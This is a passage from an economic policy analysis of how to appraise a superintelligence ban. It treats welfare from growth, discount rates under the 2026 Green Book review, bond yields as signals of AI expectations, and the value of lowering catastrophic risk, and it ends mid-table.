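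| Income rises | μ = 0 | μ = 1 | μ = 1.25 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 9 | 2.30 | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| 100 times | 99 | 4.61 | 2.74 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 times | 999 | 6.91 | 3.29 | 0.999 |
| Without limit | No limit | No limit | 4 | 1 |

A hundredfold rise in income adds 99 times current income, but if μ, the elasticity of marginal utility, is 1, that gain is worth only 4.61 times current income in welfare terms. If μ is 2, it is worth 0.99 times current income, and more than half of that comes from the first doubling.

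The bottom row shows a ceiling whenever μ is above 1. The exponent 1 − μ is then negative, so c^(1 − μ) shrinks towards zero as income grows, and the total gain can never exceed 1 / (μ − 1). Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, draws the consequence that even infinite consumption would bring only a limited gain in welfare. (He writes γ for μ.)

Jones adds a constant to the function so that being alive has positive value. Americans' choices about risk imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. On that scale, making people a hundred times richer would make a year of life 77% better if μ is 1, 46% better if it is 1.25, and 17% better if it is 2.

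All this assumes that the extra money buys more of the same kinds of things, but superintelligence might offer new ones. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use the example of Nathan Rothschild, whose fortune could not buy him an antibiotic when he was dying of an infection in 1836. They use the increase in what people pay to reduce their risk of death to estimate how much life has improved, and find that lifetime utility in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940. The standard function implies that it only about doubled. If they are right, an analyst who relied on μ alone would undervalue what a ban gives up.

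Their estimate is very sensitive to the interest rate, though. If the correct rate were four percentage points higher than the one they use, the same method would imply that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP measures what people pay for things, which can be much less than the things are worth to them. If an AI doctor charges £5 for a diagnosis and the patient would have paid £200, GDP rises by £5. The other £195 is consumer surplus, which national accounts omit. If the service becomes free, the £5 disappears from GDP too. Brynjolfsson (2025) proposes a broader measure, GDP-B, which assigns a price to free goods such as Wikipedia and adds the value of new goods such as smartphones. Superintelligence would probably produce many of both, so a figure based on GDP could miss much of its benefit.

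Longer life may be the largest omission. If people value a year of life at six years' consumption, ten extra years are worth 60 years' consumption. For someone with 40 years left to live, a hundredfold rise in income over those years would be worth 184 years' consumption at a μ of 1, 109 at 1.25 and only 40 at 2, before discounting. At a μ of 2, the ten extra years would therefore be worth more than the hundredfold rise in income. Jones makes the same point in general terms, arguing that people do not tire of extra years as quickly as they tire of extra consumption.

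An analyst should count a medical advance as forgone under the ban only if legal AI could not have made it. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is already useful to drug researchers and is far from superintelligent. The analyst would have to estimate how many treatments need AI more capable than the ban allows, and how much sooner they would arrive with it.

The economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow combined consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality into one measure of living standards, which gives some sense of how far GDP can misstate living standards in normal times. Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare* reports that living standards on this measure rose by 3% a year from the 1980s to the mid-2000s, while income rose by 2%.

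Averages also don't show how the money is distributed. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect wages to fall relative to income from capital and AI, which few people own. They cite estimates of the US Gini coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for ownership of public shares, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). In the survey's rapid scenario, the richest tenth of Americans would hold 80% of wealth by 2050.

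If the total income of 100 people with equal incomes rises a hundredfold and they share the increase equally, the average welfare gain at a μ of 1 is 4.61. If ten of them take 90% of the increase, the average falls to 2.92, though the other 90 still end up with 12 times their original income. At a μ of 2, the same split only lowers the average from 0.99 to 0.92, because people with 12 times their original income are already close to the maximum possible gain. Inequality reduces the gain most when some people get none of the increase, and at a μ of 1 the average falls to 0.09 if one person takes all of it.

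In a national appraisal that counts only gains to its own residents, Britain would have to subtract any profits that went to foreign owners of AI.

### Weighting the scenarios

No single growth rate can represent a range this wide, so an analyst should list several scenarios, value each one and weight it by its probability. The next table applies this method to income in a single year, 25 years from now. The probabilities are made up, and the unit is a year's income with only legal AI.

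| Without a ban | Probability | Gain in income | Gain in welfare, μ = 1 | Gain in welfare, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence adds nothing | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Income is 1.28 times as high | 25% | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Income is 100 times as high | 5% | 99 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| Weighted average | | 5.02 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The most likely result is that the ban forgoes nothing. An analyst who used that as the central estimate would record no cost, even though the same probabilities imply an average loss of five times annual income. But the average is also unreliable, because 99% of it comes from the scenario with a 5% chance. If that chance were 1%, the average would fall by nearly four fifths.

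Converting the gains to welfare makes the estimate depend less on the probability of explosive growth, which is small and which nobody can measure. At a μ of 2, the explosive scenario accounts for a little under half of the expected gain, and cutting its probability to 1% reduces the total by 38%. This stability makes a high μ convenient for an appraiser but is not a reason to choose one.

The utility function also has to be applied to each scenario before averaging, because the people in the poorer scenarios never receive the money from the rich one. The average income in the table is 6.02 times what legal AI would provide. An analyst who applied the utility function to that average, with a μ of 1, would get a gain of 1.80, about six times the correct 0.29.

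Real probabilities are harder to find. An analyst could multiply the chance that developers would build superintelligence without a ban by the chance that explosive growth would follow. If those were 30% and 10%, the result would be 3%. The economists' survey would support a low figure for the second probability. Erdil and Besiroglu would support a much higher one, although they give even odds of explosive growth by 2100 rather than by mid-century.

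Growth is also linked to risk and the discount rate. Jones expects the greatest danger in the same futures that bring the greatest gains, since both depend on AI becoming extremely powerful. Faster growth would also change the discount rate. An analyst who averaged the three separately would miss these links and could end up comparing the gains from a very powerful AI with the dangers of a much weaker one.

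## Discounting when the policy may change the growth rate

A country whose economy grows by 10% a year for 30 years becomes 17 times as rich, so an extra pound in year 30 does far less for its people than an extra pound today. Discount rates allow for this, but governments set them assuming that growth will stay at about 2%. A superintelligence ban might change the growth rate. An official who discounts everything at the standard rate would then overvalue a boom the ban prevents, and could undervalue a disaster it prevents.

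### The Ramsey rule

The UK builds its discount rate from a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey. If a government takes £1 from an average person today and repays them in *t* years, the formula gives the smallest repayment that would make up for the loss.

With the utility function used above for income gains, an extra pound is worth c^(−μ) to someone whose consumption is *c*. If consumption grows at a rate *g*, an extra pound in year *t* is worth only 1 / (1 + g)^(μt) as much as one today. The government may also give later wellbeing less weight simply because it comes later. Economists call the yearly rate at which it does so pure time preference, written δ. The repayment has to make up for both:

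Smallest repayment = £1 × (1 + δ)^t × (1 + g)^(μt)

At a discount rate of *r*, £1 today is equivalent to (1 + r)^t in year *t*. Setting the two expressions equal and dropping some very small terms gives the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + μg

The discount rate is impatience (δ) plus the growth rate times μ, which measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Until October 2026, Britain's Green Book used a δ of 0.5%, a μ of 1 and growth of 2%, and added 1% for catastrophic risk, for a total of 3.5%. The growth assumption therefore accounted for more than half of the rate.

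### Official rates

The table applies the main official rates to $10 trillion that arrives in year 30.

| Guidance | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Circular A-4, 2003 version | 7% | $1.3 trillion |
| Circular A-4, 2003 version | 3% | $4.1 trillion |
| Circular A-4, 2023 version (rescinded) | 2%, declining over the long run | $5.5 trillion |
| Green Book until October 2026 | 3.5% | $3.6 trillion |
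| Green Book since October 2026 | 3% | $4.1 trillion |

American agencies report results at both 3% and 7%. OMB based the 7% rate, which is for rules that mainly displace business investment, on the average pre-tax return on private capital. It based the 3% rate, which is for rules that mainly reduce consumption, on the return on long-term government debt. A superintelligence ban would stop companies investing in certain AI systems now and might leave consumers poorer later, so both rates are relevant. Growth forgone in year 30 is worth three times as much at 3% as at 7%. When a rule affects future generations, agencies may also test a lower positive rate.

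HM Treasury changed the Green Book's approach to discounting on 28 October 2026. The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut in the discount rate from 3.5% to 3% in the Budget, according to the University of York (2026). At the new rate, postponing the gains from superintelligence by ten years reduces their present value by 26%, compared with 29% at the old rate.

A lower discount rate does not consistently help either side of the argument over a ban, because it raises the present value of both a distant boom and a distant catastrophe. If the catastrophe would come soon after superintelligence arrived and the growth would build up over decades, a high rate would favour the ban by reducing the present value of the growth more than that of the catastrophe. But a low rate could also favour the ban if the appraisal counts the later generations that extinction would prevent from existing, since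 it gives them more weight.

### Different rates for different futures

Changing the growth rate shifts the Ramsey rate by much more than official rates differ from each other. The next table uses a δ of 0.5% and a μ of 1.25, the values the Treasury's reviewers recommended in June 2026.

| Growth each year for 30 years | Ramsey rate | Value today of an extra $10 trillion in year 30 |
|---|---|---|
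| −1% | −0.75% | $12.5 trillion |
| 0% | 0.5% | $8.6 trillion |
| 2% | 3% | $4.1 trillion |
| 10% | 13% | $0.26 trillion |
| 30% | 38% | Less than $1 billion |

In the top row, people end up about a quarter poorer than they are today, so protecting them from a loss of $10 trillion is worth more than $10 trillion now. An official who used a 3% discount rate throughout would undervalue that protection by two thirds and overvalue extra income in the economy growing at 10% by a factor of 16.

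These rates are right only for small additions to income in an economy whose growth the analyst already knows. A move from 2% growth to 10% is a non-marginal change, meaning that it alters the growth rate on which the discount rate depends. The first extra pounds go to people who would otherwise have the incomes of the slower economy, so a rate near 3% is appropriate. By year 30, the last extra pounds go to people 17 times richer than today, so the appropriate rate is near 13%. The value of the whole gain lies between the values that these two rates give.

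An analyst can calculate people's utility at both growth rates and discount the difference at δ alone, rather than at the Ramsey rate. The table compares the results for single years, in multiples of today's annual income.

| Year | Extra income | Value at a fixed 3% | Value at 13% | Value from utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 15.6 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 60 | 301 | 51 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

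At a fixed 3%, the present value of the boom in year 60 is more than 30 times too high. The total over all years is also infinite, because income grows faster than the discount rate, so the result would depend on when the official stopped counting. The utility method gives a finite total of about 264 years of today's income. No constant discount rate would reproduce the last column, because the required rate rises from 8.2% for year 10 to 8.7% for year 30 and 9.2% for year 60.

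Analysts can easily allow twice for the fact that richer people gain less from each extra pound. Converting extra income into welfare already allows for this. Discounting the result at 3% would allow for it again and cut the year-30 gain of 1.3 roughly in half.

Uncertainty about growth causes a different problem. Suppose there is a 90% chance of 2% growth and a 10% chance of 10% growth. Applying the Ramsey rule to the average, 2.8%, would give a discount rate of 4%. For a payment that arrives in year 30 in either case, the correct rate is only 3.3%, because most of its expected benefit comes in the slower economy. The gains from superintelligence would arrive only in the faster economy, so both rates are far too low for them. This is another reason to value each scenario separately before averaging.

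All these corrections reduce the value of the growth that a ban forgoes, which helps the case for a ban, but they don't automatically raise the value of avoiding a catastrophe. If catastrophe is most likely in the same futures as explosive growth, its victims would be rich, and the low discount rates for poor futures would not apply to their losses.

### The 2026 review of the Green Book rate

Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) is the fullest recent official treatment of these problems. The Treasury appointed them in December 2025, and over six months they surveyed interested parties, consulted academic panels and re-estimated each part of the British discount rate. The table gives the terms in their risk-free rate, the rate for a benefit that is certain to arrive.

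| Term | Previous value | Recommended value | Range they find plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% or 0.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (μ) | 1 | 1.25 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Growth in consumption per person (g) | 2% | 1.5% | 1% to 1.75% |
| Rare disasters (R) | None | −0.5% | −1% to 0% |

With the new term, the calculation is:

r = δ + μg + R = 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

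They rounded this up to 2% because they regard the Ramsey rule as a simplification and wanted to check it against other evidence. Inflation-linked British government bonds yielded about 2% above inflation in June 2026, and 2% also agreed with their survey and much of the guidance in other countries.

The old growth figure was the average for 1949 to 1999. The new one is close to the average for the last 50 years and to the long-run assumption of the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster. Even the top of the plausible range, 1.75%, is below the old figure. Many survey respondents expected growth to fall to 1% over the next century. These growth assumptions are reasonable for appraising a hospital, but they leave out the futures in which a superintelligence ban would forgo the largest gains.

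The rare-disaster term is new to the Green Book. People who fear a severe depression or a war will pay more for savings that keep their value, because each pound would matter more to them afterwards. This lowers the risk-free rate. In a rough calculation where growth is otherwise 1.5% a year, even a 5% chance that people will be half as rich in 30 years as they are now lowers the 30-year rate by about half a percentage point, which is the size of the reviewers' adjustment.

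Under the old guidance, the extra 1%, known as L, covered existential risk, the risk of individual death and the risk that a project would become obsolete, with no breakdown. Freeman and Groom keep the 1% but treat it as a premium for systematic risk, the tendency of a project's benefits to rise and fall with the economy. A new railway, for example, carries more passengers in a boom, when people need its benefits least. Welfare-based models could justify a premium of 0.5%, evidence from financial markets suggested 1.9%, and survey respondents favoured something near 1%.

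Adding that 1% to the risk-free 2% gives their headline rate of 3%. Freeman and Groom would lower it to 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and to 2.25% for years 76 to 125, mainly because nobody knows whether growth will settle at a permanently lower rate. HM Treasury's previous schedule fell from 3.5% to 3.0% after year 30 and to 2.5% after year 75.

The systematic-risk argument applies far more strongly to superintelligence than to a railway, because the largest gains from superintelligence would come only in futures where the whole economy was booming. Freeman and Groom warn that ignoring such a link inflates the estimated benefits of a project. The 1% premium they chose for the average public project would be much too small for the growth forgone under a ban.

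They would also end the separate 1.5% rate for health. Officials would convert health effects into money, let the value of health rise by perhaps 2% a year as people got richer, and discount the result at the ordinary rate. This makes little difference in normal times but would matter more in a boom, because people 17 times richer would pay far more to stay alive. If the value of health rose in line with income, growth of 10% and a discount rate of 13% would reduce the value of a life saved by only about 3% a year, compared with 13% a year for an extra pound.

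For most proposals the reviewers want officials to use a single rate, with no tests of alternatives. They make an exception for the largest and most complex projects, which they call transformational, and accept that these "may even affect the growth rate of the economy itself." For these they recommend explicit welfare analysis in place of a standard discount rate. For a superintelligence ban this could take the form:

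Welfare = sum over scenarios and years of probability × population × u(consumption per person) / (1 + δ)^t

Officials would calculate this with and without the ban, then convert the difference into pounds using the welfare value of an extra pound today. The utility function would have to include Jones's constant for the value of being alive, because otherwise officials could not use the formula to compare a world with people to a world without them. The results would also depend heavily on the probabilities, which cannot be derived from a discount rate.

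The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, whose research was part of the review's evidence, had also questioned whether existing methods suited transformational projects. It wrote in *Shaping the future under uncertainty* that its concern was "not solely the level of the discount rate".

Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, the University of York reported. They also agreed to review the headline rate every five years. The rest of the review may not be policy, so an official would need to check both the advice on transformational projects and the lower rate for disaster protection against the Treasury's October guidance.

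### Whether a ban is a form of social insurance

That lower rate is for what Freeman and Groom call social insurance projects, which protect society against severe risks and bring their greatest benefits when the economy is in acute decline. Their main example is pandemic preparation, but they also include preventing the largest terrorist attacks. Because the benefits come when people are poorest, the reviewers replace the usual premium of 1% with −0.5%. This gives a discount rate of 1.5% for the first 30 years, 1.0% up to year 75 and 0.75% up to year 125. A department would have to persuade the Treasury that its project qualified.

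A superintelligence ban has a good claim to a lower discount rate if the danger is a disaster that most people would survive. For example, an AI system could disable power grids and payment systems across the world and leave the survivors much poorer for decades. If a ban prevented this, as counter-terrorism prevents attacks, its benefits would come in the future where an extra pound was worth most.

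Extinction fits the definition less well because it leaves no impoverished survivors for whom an extra pound would be especially valuable. If the ban prevented extinction, people would go on living at whatever incomes a world without superintelligence provided. Those lives may be worth an enormous amount, which is a reason to count them fully in the benefits, but the reviewers' argument for a lower discount rate does not apply to them.

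A low discount rate favours a vaccine stockpile, because the stockpile's costs come mostly at the start and its benefits come later. Much of the cost of a ban, however, would also come decades later, as lost growth. Suppose a ban avoids an expected loss of 8 in year 10 and forgoes expected growth of 12 in year 30. Its net benefit is about 1.0 at a discount rate of 3%, but −0.8 at 1.5%, because the lower rate raises the value of the forgone growth more than that of the avoided loss. If supporters of a ban persuaded the government to use the social insurance rate, the appraisal could therefore become less favourable.

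Discounting the avoided loss at 1.5% and the forgone growth at 3% would give a net benefit of 1.9. This is closer to the economic logic, since the growth would have arrived when people were rich. However, the reviewers' schedule has one rate for a project's net benefits, and a department that chose a separate rate for each side could be accused of choosing rates to get the answer it wanted. Explicit welfare analysis is safer because it values each gain and loss according to how rich people are when it happens.

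### Extinction risk in the discount rate

If humanity might not exist in 100 years, a benefit due in 100 years might have nobody to enjoy it. Some economists therefore add the yearly chance of extinction, *q*, to the discount rate:

r = δ + μg + q

Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change used a pure time discount rate of 0.1% a year, and justified it mainly by the chance of extinction. Some people who worry about AI would put the annual risk of extinction far higher. At 1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving a century, so adding this risk to the discount rate reduces the value of benefits in year 100 by nearly two thirds.

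This reasoning is sound when the policy does not affect the risk. A new railway, for example, does not change the chance that an asteroid will hit. But a superintelligence ban is meant to change *q*. If an analyst discounts the ban's benefits at a rate that includes the risk without the ban, a more dangerous technology makes the future look less worth protecting.

To see how large the error can be, take a society that produces one unit of welfare a year for as long as it exists, and a discount rate of 2% excluding extinction risk. If q is the yearly risk of extinction, the present value of the society's future is 1 / (0.02 + q). If that risk is 1% without a ban and 0.2% with one, the future is worth 33.3 without the ban and 45.5 with it, so the ban is worth 12.1.

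The circular method credits the ban each year with 0.8% of the 33.3, or 0.27, and discounts this stream at 3%, for a total of 8.9. The next table repeats the comparison for a greater danger.

| Yearly risk without the ban | Yearly risk with the ban | Correct benefit | Benefit by the circular method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 12.1 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 37.1 | 6.8 |

When AI risk rises tenfold, the correct benefit of the ban triples, but the circular method shows it falling. Analysts can avoid this error by leaving AI risk out of the common discount rate and giving each future its own probability of survival. Risks that the ban does not affect, such as asteroids, can stay in the rate.

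Opponents of a ban must also account for the risk when they estimate the growth a ban would forgo, because people would benefit from that growth only if they survived. If superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone before the gains arrived, an analyst should multiply those gains by 0.9.

The old 3.5% rate had a similar circularity, because its catastrophic-risk term included existential risk. A British official appraising a ban a year ago would have discounted the benefit of preventing extinction partly because extinction might happen. Freeman and Groom removed that justification when they redefined the term as a premium for systematic risk. Their rare-disaster term could cause a smaller problem of the same kind, since it too should change if a ban made survivable disasters less likely. That change would raise the risk-free rate, whereas a lower risk of extinction would reduce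 it.

### What interest rates reveal about expected AI

The Ramsey rule describes how much a government should value the future, and it can also help explain interest rates. People have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer in 20 years, or dead by then, and those who expect to be richer may also want to borrow against their future income. Either expectation means borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract lenders.

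In a 2023 essay and a later paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to test whether financial markets expect transformative AI. They considered AI that either brings growth of 30% a year or causes extinction, and argued that a strong expectation of either would raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. They found that real rates in different countries tended to be higher when people expected faster growth. Since long-term rates were low by historical standards, they concluded that markets were not expecting transformative AI soon.

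Real interest rates have risen since the lows of the early 2020s but remain far below what explosive growth would imply. In June 2026 British government bonds yielded 1.7% above inflation over 10 years and 2.2% over 30, according to the Bank of England figures that Freeman and Groom cite. If investors were certain that growth of 30% a year would begin in 20 years, the 30-year yield would be about 13% under the Ramsey rule.

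But few people are certain, and small probabilities raise yields only slightly. The table shows how much a chance of transformative AI would add to those June yields. It assumes that a bond becomes almost worthless to its owner if AI brings immense wealth or extinction before the bond matures.

| Chance of transformation before the bond matures | Added to the 10-year yield | Added to the 30-year yield |
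|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 7.3 points | 2.4 points |

A 50% chance of an AI boom or catastrophe within ten years would be easy to see in bond yields, but a 10% chance within 30 years would be almost impossible to detect, because nobody knows precisely enough what yields would be without AI. The ranges that Freeman and Groom find plausible for the terms they use would allow a risk-free rate anywhere from 0% to 3.1%. The result of appraising a ban can easily depend on whether the chance of a boom or catastrophe is 1% or 10%, and bond yields are little help in telling which it is.

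Critics also doubt that the average investor has thought carefully about AI. An investor who has, and who expects rates to rise, can bet against long-term bonds, but may lose money for years while waiting for others to agree. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answer that the bet pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, which could happen long before the technology arrives. This is a fair reply for someone who expects the market to notice in time, but it doesn't much help a pension fund whose managers have to report results every quarter.

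Expectations of AI could also push rates down by leading people to save more. Workers who fear losing their jobs would save more even if the economy was about to boom, and so would people who expect a severe disaster that they would probably survive. People who hope to buy decades of extra life from a future AI company would also have a strong reason to save. Governments affect yields too, and Freeman and Groom partly attribute the past gap between market yields and the Green Book's risk-free rate to large-scale bond buying by central banks.

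The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the link more directly using American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, that would mean investors had lowered their growth forecasts or now thought extreme outcomes less likely. With so few releases, other news may account for part of the movement.

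Even a sharp rise in yields would not show whether a ban was worthwhile, because investors would push rates up whether they expected a boom or extinction. Share prices could help distinguish the two, because a boom would probably raise company profits and extinction would end them. In Britain, a rise in yields could still affect the appraisal through the discount rate. Freeman and Groom suggest reviewing the official rate early if it moves well away from market yields or if growth forecasts change substantially.

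## Putting a value on a lower risk of catastrophe

Governments already put a money value on small changes in the risk of death when they appraise crash barriers or limits on air pollution. An appraiser could value the lower chance of catastrophe under a ban in the same way. The value would be very large because a catastrophe would threaten everyone.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,420 to remove that risk. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that total the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for a small reduction in risk and isn't meant as the price of a particular person's life.

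Analysts estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay for a lower risk of death, or by studying choices such as the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. The current American figure is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). It was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and incomes.

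British officials can use a similar figure, the value of a prevented fatality, or count quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poor health counts for less. In *Cost Benefit Analysis*, the Treasury minister Livermore (2025) told Parliament that the Green Book values a QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices. On that basis, 40 more healthy years are worth £2.8 million, or about £2.1 million if officials discount them at 1.5% a year. NICE, the government body that decides what treatments the health service in England should fund, generally uses a lower figure of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025).

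To value a lower national risk, an analyst multiplies three numbers:

Value of lower risk = population × fall in each person's risk of death × value of a statistical life

If a ban lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point, it would avoid 3.4 million expected deaths among 340 million Americans. That is worth $48 trillion, or $142,000 per person, which is more than one and a half times the country's yearly GDP. For Britain's 69 million people, the same reduction is worth £1.9 trillion, or £28,000 per person, at £2.8 million per death avoided. At NICE's values, it would be worth only £8,000 to £12,000 per person.

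The expected number of lives saved is an average. In 99 cases out of 100, cutting the risk by one percentage point would make no difference, and in the other it would save the whole population.

### How much Jones would spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones argues a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. He admits that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. In earlier work, he and two co-authors calculated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming it would kill 0.44% of people.

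The comparison is also loose because people who stayed at home in 2020 mainly protected themselves, whereas a country that pays to prevent extinction also benefits other countries, as Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk*.

Jones's model does not depend on the pandemic. In it, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety, and a catastrophe either happens after about ten years or never happens. The person spends on safety until another dollar of it is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. This gives:

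Safety spending / consumption = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of remaining life in years of consumption. At $10 million per life and consumption of $56,000 a year, that value is about 180 years. He treats a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01 as lower bounds. With those values, the formula gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

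The full model gives a much higher figure. Its central case assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
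|---|---|
| Central case | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Most of the gap between 1.8% and 15.8% comes from the assumed effectiveness of spending, which is about 0.28 in the central case instead of 0.01. Jones had no data to estimate it from. If spending were a fifth as effective as he assumes, or the initial risk were 0.1%, the best amount to spend would be zero, because even the first dollar would reduce the risk too little to be worth spending.

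He therefore ran 10 million simulations with varied inputs, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The average was 8.1% of GDP, but a third of the simulations gave zero. When he raised the upper limit on the risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones summed this up as a case for spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. About 65% of the main simulations support that figure.

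These percentages don't estimate the value of a ban, because Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari questions whether safety can be separated from development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development. The economist Gans argues in *I think we will be ok* that drastically slowing AI is the only method anyone has for reducing the risk. If so, most of what society would give up for safety is economic growth, a loss that Jones's model leaves out.

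An appraiser can still use the benefit side of the model. In the central case, removing half a percentage point of risk is worth about 60% of a year's GDP to people already alive, whether a government achieves it through research grants or a ban.

### Shulman and Thornley's argument

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the interests of people alive today already justify governments spending far more on preventing catastrophes than they do now. Longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future, often argue that extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent so many future lives, but Shulman and Thornley think governments don't need this argument to justify the spending.

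They consider a ten-year American package against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and put its cost at under $400 billion. They assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, an average American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package would therefore save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

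At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation then used, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays at the start and gets all the benefit after ten years, so a 7% discount rate reduces the benefit to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today. Shulman and Thornley consider a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk more realistic. With that cut, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

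In Shulman and Thornley's cautious version, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.062 percentage points, or about 1 chance in 1,600. It is hard to say whether it would lower the risk that much. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Imagining these worlds makes the claim easier to understand but adds no evidence for it.

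The result is also weak evidence about a ban. Most of the $400 billion would go on pandemic defences, and at most $10 billion would go on AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley include paying researchers to abandon technologies that pose even very small risks among the policies that would cost living people too much for voters to accept. A ban would have to pass the cost-benefit test on its own costs. With their cautious inputs, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth about $6.5 trillion to Americans, so a ban that did this could cost them at most that much and still pass.

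Some longtermists object that the argument concedes too much. They say a person might think it especially bad for their own generation to be humanity's last, for reasons that concern the past as much as the future, and might want the government to act on that view. They add that a favourable benefit-cost ratio may persuade civil servants but rarely persuades voters. Shulman and Thornley can accept the second point, because their proposal concerns which policies a government should fund, and campaigners can defend those policies however they like.

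### When everyone is at risk

At $14.2 million each, the lives of all Americans come to about $4,800 trillion, more than 20 times the combined wealth of all US households. Someone who would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death cannot pay $14.2 million to avoid certain death.

The utility function from the section on growth shows when this becomes a problem. Suppose a year of life is worth six years' consumption, as in Jones's earlier work, and people can remove a risk of dying now by giving up a share of their consumption every year for the rest of their lives. The table compares the largest share they would give up with the result of simple multiplication.

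| Risk removed | Simple multiplication | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| 50% | 300% | 95% | 75% |
| 100% | 600% | 99.8% | 86% |

The usual method overstates the value of a one-percentage-point reduction in risk by only 3% to 6%, but an appraiser who thinks a ban would lower the risk by 50 percentage points can't use the method.

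The death of everyone may not be exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. The sum leaves out the end of families, languages and everything people hoped to pass on, so it may be too low. Chevalier raises the possibility that the public regards extinction as less bad than the sum. She looks at what governments spend on protection against asteroids, which could also kill everyone. By her rough estimate, American programmes cost about $3 billion and lowered the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 0.0012 percentage points. That saves about 4,000 expected lives at $0.75 million each, a tenth of Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million for a life ten years from now.

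The asteroid figure depends on Chevalier's guess that the programmes halved the danger. Spending may also be low for reasons other than people placing a low value on survival. In a 2023 poll that she cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that people find tiny probabilities hard to judge and that each country may leave the others to pay. An appraiser who used $0.75 million would be treating what may be a policy failure as evidence of what people want.

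Official values also come mostly from working adults, while a catastrophe would kill children too. In 2023 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed counting a child's life at twice the adult value, which would raise the American total by about a fifth. The economist Kip Viscusi saw "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach (quoted in Federal Register, 2026). Because the values also depend on income, *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) advises analysts to show how benefits and costs fall on different populations.

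The next table puts the main choices together for a one-point cut.

| Assumptions | Value to Americans |
|---|---|
| $14.2 million per life, no discounting | $48 trillion |
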